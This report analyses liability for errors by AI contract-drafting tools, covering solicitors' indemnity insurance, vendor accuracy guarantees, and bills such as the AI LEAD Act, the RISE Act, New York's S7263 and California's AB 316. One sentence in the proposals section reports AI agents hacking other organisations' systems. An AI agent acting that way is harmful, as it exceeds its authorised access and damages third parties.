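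The rules also contain a closed list of permitted exclusions, and AI is not on it. The exclusion for cyber events mentions computer failures, so an insurer might try to use it, but it cannot reduce cover for a firm's civil liability to its clients. When the SRA proposed the clause, it added that this cover must continue where a firm has used "automated technology". In its explanatory note, the SRA gave auto-generated advice as an example and said it had deliberately left the term undefined because chatbots and AI would develop.

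An exclusion like Berkley's would therefore be invalid in a solicitor's compulsory policy, at least for claims over legal work. It might be valid in the extra cover that larger firms buy. Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors' PII renewal review* (2026) notes that the minimum terms do not apply to those policies. If a firm had £3 million of compulsory cover and £7 million of extra cover with an AI exclusion, a £5 million claim over an AI drafting error could leave £2 million uninsured. Frank Maher, a solicitor who advises on these policies, told the Law Gazette that he expected insurers to seek AI exclusions in due course, as they had with cyber risks.

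It can also be unclear what counts as one claim when an AI tool repeats an error. Suppose a firm's drafting tool puts the same defective cap into 500 clients' contracts, and each client loses £20,000. The rules forbid an overall limit on what the insurer pays, so if these are 500 claims, the policy covers the whole £10 million, less any excess on each. But an insurer may treat claims that arise from one act, or from similar acts in related transactions, as a single claim. The minimum cover would then be £3 million. Contracts for unconnected clients are probably not related transactions, but the insurer could argue that installing a faulty tool was one act.

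### American lawyers without insurance

Most American states let lawyers practise without malpractice insurance. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Who We Are* says that Oregon lawyers have had to buy basic cover from the fund since 1978, and that Idaho is the only other state to require cover. Above the Law reported that a task force in Washington State found that 14% of the state's private-practice lawyers were uninsured. The state bar's board still rejected compulsory insurance.

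Washington instead requires disclosure. Since September 2021, with limited exceptions, lawyers with less than $100,000 of cover per claim have had to tell clients so and get their written consent, according to Holland & Knight's *Washington State-Licensed Lawyers Take Note* (2021). It is doubtful that clients understand such notices or feel able to change lawyers, according to *The Politics of Lawyer Regulation* from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. A lawyer with $100,000 of cover need not disclose anything, but that amount is less than a third of the design firm's loss.

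An uninsured lawyer with plenty of savings has more reason to check an AI's draft than an insured lawyer does. If the uninsured lawyer has few assets, they have less to lose, and a client harmed by an error may recover almost nothing.

### Suppliers that stand behind their output

Some suppliers offer to pay for mistakes rather than disclaim liability. New Law Journal's *Regulator finds gaps in AI safeguards* describes research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales. Consumers in that research wanted a minimum guarantee of accuracy before using AI for legal problems.

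In June 2024 the British company Orbital Witness began offering insurance on the output of its AI tool for home purchases. Artificial Lawyer's *Orbital Witness to Offer GenAI Accuracy Insurance in Legal Tech World First* (2024) reports that First Title was the insurer and that law firms paid an extra fee. If an AI error led to a compensation claim, First Title's policy would cover it and the law firm would not have to claim on its own policy, according to Tech.eu's *UK legaltech startup Orbital Witness offers world first "AI reliance" insurance* (2024). A claim on the firm's own policy could have raised its premiums.

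In July 2026, the American law firm Crosby, which uses AI to review and negotiate commercial contracts, said it would seek professional liability insurance for AI agents that work without a lawyer's review. Its lawyers were still reviewing every piece of work at the time, and Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby to Insure Its Agents for Legal Liability* (2026) notes that the firm had not named an insurer. The policy would have to insure Crosby itself because an AI cannot owe damages, although the article describes the plan as treating the agent like a lawyer. Crosby has a reason to want special cover, since Bassingthwaighte warns that an ordinary policy may not treat unreviewed AI work as a professional service.

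Goodman argues in *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance to protect themselves* that unsupervised output would not meet the professional rules on legal advice. She also quotes a competitor, Jake Sendar, who thinks the plan would reduce such a firm to selling software with insurance. A client with a defective cap might still be better off with well-insured software than with a careful but uninsured lawyer.

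Other new policies cover businesses that use AI. Testudo, a specialist in AI insurance, designed one that covers third parties' financial losses from careless errors in AI output. According to Big "I", Testudo was not yet insuring vendors that customise a model for a specific application, so the design firm's contract service would probably not have qualified. Testudo's reason was that technology E&O policies already covered these vendors. But Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* reports that some insurers are declining to cover AI output under those policies, so a contract service could have no cover under either type of policy.

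### Is a guarantee evidence of accuracy?

A guarantee could help customers who cannot see how accurate a drafting tool is, because it costs an inaccurate supplier more than an accurate one. Suppose, as before, that a customer has a 5% chance of a breach in which a wrong cap costs $360,000. A supplier that guarantees the full loss can expect to pay $1,800 per contract if it gets 10% of caps wrong, but only $180 if it gets 1% wrong. If contracts sell for $500, only the more accurate supplier can afford the guarantee, so customers can infer that a supplier that offers it is probably accurate.

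How much a guarantee shows about a supplier's quality depends on how much it promises to pay. If the guarantee is capped at $10,000, its expected cost is $50 for the poor supplier and $5 for the good one, and the poor supplier may still offer it as advertising. A promise to refund a $200 fee would have an expected cost of only $1 for the poor supplier. A guarantee that expires after a year would also be weak evidence of quality, because many bad clauses do no harm until later.

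Insurance can further weaken a guarantee as a signal of quality, because good and bad suppliers can both offer one if the insurer charges them the same premium. The insurer has to test the tools to tell them apart. In Legal Futures' *Lawtech firm launches "world-first" insurance guarantee for GenAI*, Orbital Witness said that First Title would keep testing its tool's output and could investigate the tool more thoroughly than any one law firm. First Title's approval is more convincing than a vendor's own claims because First Title stood to lose money if its tests were poor. Still, an insurer only needs premiums to exceed claims, so it can profit from covering an inaccurate tool if customers seldom discover the errors.

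Certification is a related approach. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a technical standard with audits and insurance. Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026) announced that its system had met AIUC's standard for security, safety and reliability. The certificate gives buyers evidence that someone outside Harvey examined the system, but it is not a promise to compensate a client for a bad clause.

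A full guarantee can also make customers less careful, as insurance does for lawyers. That would matter little for the design firm, which was unlikely to spot the error by reading the clause, but a law firm might stop making checks that catch errors. A supplier could limit the problem by guaranteeing only contracts that a lawyer had reviewed, but this would make the product much less attractive to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

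The supplier must also be able to pay. AIUC warns in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that reliance on a few foundation models could produce correlated losses, meaning many claims from the same cause. AIUC sells insurance against such risks, but the concern is reasonable. If a model update introduces errors into the liability caps in thousands of contracts, a small vendor that could have paid for one mistake may go bankrupt. Its guarantee would then be worth little to customers unless a solvent insurer backed it.

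## Proposed and recent changes to the rules

Suppliers mostly choose whether to guarantee their output or disclaim responsibility for it. Several legislatures have considered making that choice for them, but by December 2026 most proposals that would have shifted the cost of a bad contract had stalled, been narrowed or been dropped.

### The AI LEAD Act: making developers pay

The *AI LEAD Act* would do the most to make developers pay for bad legal drafting. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and count "financial or reputational injury" as harm. That would remove the economic loss rule, which usually defeats product liability claims over contracts.

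A claimant could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the system or in its warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and "unreasonably dangerous" condition. The last ground would not require proof of carelessness or a contract with the developer.

A badly drafted liability cap probably does not make software "unreasonably dangerous", because American courts have mostly used that phrase for products that hurt people. A claimant could reply that if financial injury counts as harm, financial danger must be enough. A broken promise would be easier to prove. If a developer had advertised that its tool's clauses "cap all liability", a user would only have to show that the clause did not cap all liability and that this caused the loss.

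A user who claims that the design was careless would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as adding a step that compares each draft with the customer's instructions. But a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if defects ordinarily cause that kind of mistake.

A deployer that only licensed an AI system could leave the case if the developer was before the court and able to pay, but it would take the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach. But anyone who designs or codes an AI application counts as a developer, so a contract service that built its own drafting tool on another company's model would probably be liable as the developer of that tool.

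Disclaimers would offer much less protection, because the bill would make terms unenforceable if they waive a right or unreasonably limit liability. A $100 liability cap would be hard to defend when the loss is $360,000. A good warning would defeat a claim about inadequate warnings, but not one about design or a broken promise. The liability provisions contain no rule that reduces damages when a user failed to check the output. Unless courts applied such a rule from state law, users would have less reason to check.

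In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argues that lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, says that victims cannot prove fault when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model. The design firm's contract service could well be one of those companies.

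The institute wrote two model bills, but neither would help the design firm much. Its strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm. Another model bill, from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would treat the most advanced models as products under state law, but the economic loss rule would probably still apply.

The main objection to the AI LEAD Act is that it does not settle what makes software defective, as the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) points out. This is a serious problem for contracts, because a user who regrets a clause can easily call it a defect. A developer that might owe the full value of any customer's deal could refuse to draft liability caps or charge far more for them. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* also questions whether it is fair to apply the act to harm from before its enactment. Developers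 could not have adjusted their prices for that risk.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A more recent Senate proposal would also make developers liable for financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, though the report did not identify a specific bill.

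Two proposals from autumn 2026 concern harm caused by AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In response to agents hacking other organisations' systems, Hawley announced a separate bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. An occasional drafting error would seldom be reckless.

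### The RISE Act: leaving the loss with the professional

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would make AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a licensed professional uses the product while serving a client. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

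In return, the developer would have to publish three things:

- a model card, which is a technical document on the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limits;
- the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those hidden from users, although it could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave reasons;
- a clear guide for professionals to the product's known failures and appropriate uses.

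The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that sells someone else's AI under its own brand, so the contract service could qualify too. The immunity has no stated exception for contract claims, so read literally, it could stop a law firm from enforcing a promise of accuracy that the firm had negotiated and paid for.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Lummis, 2025) argues that professionals should keep the duty to verify what AI gives them, and that legal uncertainty discourages investment in professional tools. The case for the bill is strongest where only the lawyer could have caught the mistake. For example, the design firm's lawyer can ask what cap the firm wanted, which the AI developer does not know.

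De Chiara and colleagues' economic model also offers some support for the bill. In it, making the expert pay for errors gives everyone the right incentives if buyers can see how accurate the AI is, and published test results could help them judge that. But the bill requires only that a model card match industry standards and be as rigorous as other developers' cards. A card that reports an average score might not show how accurately the AI handles liability caps.

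The bill has a more serious gap when even a competent lawyer's check would have missed the error. The client then cannot recover from the lawyer, and the developer's immunity would leave the client with the whole loss, even if the developer could cheaply have prevented the error. For purely financial losses, the immunity may matter less than it seems to, because American clients already have great difficulty suing a developer they never dealt with.

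Under the bill, a developer can also keep its immunity by disclosing a fault without fixing it. Suppose the contract service discovers on 1 March that its tool confuses direct and indirect loss. It has 30 days to update its documents, or it can lose its immunity for harm that the missing update causes after that deadline. If it publishes the fault on time but doesn't fix the tool, it stays immune unless a court finds that leaving the tool unchanged was reckless.

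PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed the bill still in committee in June 2026. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### The design firm under both bills

The table shows who would probably bear the design firm's $360,000 loss if either bill became law, assuming the client would have accepted the cap the firm wanted.

| Who used the contract service | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
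|---|---|---|
| The firm, if it is a company | The firm, unless it can defeat the service's liability cap | The firm, as now |
| A self-employed designer | The service or the developer, if the designer proves one of the bill's grounds | The designer, as now |
| A lawyer acting for the firm | The lawyer, if careless, with a possible claim against the service | The lawyer, if careless, with no claim against the service; otherwise the firm |

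Under the AI LEAD Act, the result could depend on whether the designer had set up a company. The section on who can sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and government attorneys general. A self-employed designer could recover the $360,000, while a company with the same contract probably could not use the new federal claim. The omission of companies looks more like a drafting mistake than a policy, because the bill has headings about harm to a "business or consumer".

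The company might still benefit from the ban on unreasonable liability caps, which also covers liability under state law. It could bring an ordinary contract claim against the service and argue that the cap in the service's terms was unenforceable. If it won that argument and proved that the service had been careless, it could recover $360,000 instead of a few hundred dollars in fees.

The RISE Act would make no difference to a firm that used the service without a lawyer. Even if a lawyer later approved the draft, the immunity might not apply, because the firm, not the lawyer, had used the AI. If the lawyer had used it, the lawyer would owe the firm $360,000 for missing such a basic error and could not recover any of it from the service. That would give the lawyer a strong reason to check the draft, though insurance would weaken that incentive.

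### New York's bill on chatbots that act as professionals

New York considered making businesses compensate users for unlicensed legal advice from chatbots, but later narrowed the proposal and removed users' right to compensation. As introduced in April 2025, Bill S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred anyone who owned, operated or deployed a chatbot from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be illegal coming from an unlicensed person. It covered law, medicine and several other professions. A person could have sued for actual damages, and telling users that they were talking to a machine would have been no defence.

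The original bill exempted developers that licensed their technology to someone else. OpenAI would have been responsible for ChatGPT, which it runs itself, but a contract service built on OpenAI's model would have been responsible for its own chatbot. If a court had decided that drafting the design firm's cap was legal practice, the firm could have claimed $360,000 without proving carelessness. The bill ruled out one kind of notice as a defence but did not expressly ban liability caps, so the service would still have relied on its terms.

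The bill's sponsors wanted only licensed humans to give professional advice, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). Opponents said the bill went much further than its stated purpose of stopping chatbots from impersonating professionals. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that courts would have to guess where information ended and professional practice began.

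In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that a company could be liable for a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI and never claimed to be a lawyer. The council also feared that the bill would stop lawyers from using AI in their own work. It had a point about honest disclosure, but knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not help the design firm see that its cap covers the wrong kind of loss.

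In May 2026 the New York State Senate printed a much narrower version of the bill. It bars operators from knowingly permitting their chatbots to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. A notice that the chatbot is not human is still no defence, but operators are not responsible if users deliberately get around their safeguards. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. This version removes the private claim for damages, although the bill's title still includes the phrase "liability for damages".

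Under this version, the design firm would still bear its $360,000 loss. A contract service could comply by ensuring that its chatbot never posed as a lawyer, even if the chatbot drafted contracts badly. The bill would encourage honesty about who wrote a contract but do almost nothing to encourage checking it for errors.

Neither version became law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the day the legislature adjourned. To continue, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027. New York passed other AI bills that session, including restrictions on chatbots for children, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026).

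### Licensing AI legal services instead of banning them

Other states have tried allowing new kinds of legal business under certain conditions. Arizona requires each law firm with non-lawyer owners to have a lawyer responsible for compliance. It also licenses legal paraprofessionals, who are not lawyers but can advise people on matters such as divorce and eviction. A chatbot cannot get this license because applicants must be human.

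Utah went further in 2020, when its Supreme Court began a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved businesses can offer legal services that the usual rules forbid, including services delivered by software. The regulator looks for three kinds of harm: customers getting a wrong or unsuitable legal result, failing to use a legal right because of bad advice, or buying a service they did not need. Businesses must report data on their services and complaints. The trial is due to end in August 2027. In 2024 a working group of the Minnesota State Bar Association recommended exploring a similar sandbox for AI tools that help people who cannot afford lawyers.

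A business in a sandbox has a reason to check its output, because it can lose its permission to operate if customers suffer harm. But customers may not discover a bad contract, or complain about it, until the sandbox has ended.

A 2016 North Carolina statute offers a model for registering websites that generate legal documents from customers' answers. A provider is not practising law if it registers with the state bar and meets certain conditions. A North Carolina lawyer must have reviewed every template, including every part that might appear in a finished document. The provider must tell customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer, and it may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover.

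The Texas exemption requires little more than a notice. North Carolina also requires a notice, but adds a lawyer's check and bars suppliers from using a contract to exclude liability for their mistakes. If North Carolina's rules covered the service the design firm used, the supplier's liability cap would not limit the firm's $360,000 claim, though the firm would still have to prove a breach.

This statute is a poor fit for language models because a lawyer can review 300 prewritten clauses in advance but not every sentence a model might write. A provider could comply by letting the AI choose only among approved clauses, which would make the product safer but less flexible. To cover contracts that the AI writes freely, a state would need a different check, such as regular tests on sample instructions or a lawyer's review of a random sample of finished drafts, but it could leave the ban on disclaimers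 unchanged.

The argument for opening up the market is that more people would get legal help, which is also the argument against banning chatbots. The argument against opening it up is that customers who cannot judge legal work cannot judge the provider either, so a licence may lead them to trust the service more than they should. Compulsory insurance would help with this problem, as it does for the AI law firms that the SRA has authorised in England.

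### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. An airline in California could not argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, as Air Canada seemed to argue in *Moffatt*.

The statute leaves every other defence intact. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The statute does not create a new claim, remove the economic loss rule, or cancel a contractual liability cap. The design firm's contract service could not defend itself by blaming the model, but it could still argue that the firm should have read the clause.

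Under AB 316, users therefore still have a reason to check AI drafts, and suppliers keep their disclaimers. Supporters can say that the law saves claimants the cost of fighting a bad argument, which matters more as agents act with less supervision. A critic could fairly reply that courts were already rejecting the argument. Congress may also decide how far states can legislate on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years.

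### The directive the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for claimants to connect a defendant's fault to the harm. A claimant would first have had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output and the output had caused the damage. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

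For AI that was not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk AI, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if a company refused.

If the design firm had proved that its contract service never tested its liability caps, the directive could have spared the firm from showing exactly how the missing tests led to the bad clause. But national law would still have decided whether the firm could recover purely financial loss, so its prospects would have been better in France than in Germany.

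A larger obstacle was the preamble, in which the Commission saw no need to cover cases where an AI only provided information or advice and a human then decided to act on it, because the human's decision is easy to trace. A firm that reads and signs an AI's draft looks much like that case, so the directive might have helped mainly where an AI agent concluded the contract itself.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. Some governments and companies had doubted that the EU needed another liability law on top of the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. The best argument for his position is that the other two laws leave a gap,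 because the Product Liability Directive excludes purely financial loss and the AI Act regulates suppliers without giving users a claim for damages.

The AI Act also does not treat ordinary legal drafting tools as high-risk. Its high-risk list covers AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or to do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. A tool built for arbitrators deciding disputes could be on the list, but a contract generator for businesses or a research tool for their lawyers is not. Suppliers of chatbots for these uses mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, a duty that does not cover whether the contract is correct.

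### Whether existing law is enough

England has no comparable bill. The Law Commission is reviewing whether the product liability rules in the 1987 Act suit digital products and AI, and it planned to consult in the second half of 2026. Parliament would have to enact any recommendations, and the firm would benefit only if they covered financial loss.

In the United States, the American Law Institute, the private body that publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. It is writing "principles", which suggest how the law should develop, because courts have decided too few cases to restate. Judges could adopt the principles without waiting for Congress, but would not have to.

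The UKJT thinks existing English law can deal with harm from AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. The history of legal software supports this view. Judges decided *Moffatt* and *Krafton* without an AI statute, while the Texas legislature had to rewrite its law within months of a ruling on one computer program. A statute that defines AI or a chatbot today could go out of date just as fast.

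Courts can adapt the law only if cases reach them, and low liability caps, arbitration and private settlements keep many disputes away. If claimants can't afford to invoke a flexible rule, it gives developers little reason to improve their models.

People can also think existing law works and still want a different result. At the same hearing, Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Under English law, if the service took care and promised nothing more, the design firm already bears its own loss. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the firm could realistically have checked the clause, which clearer law cannot settle.
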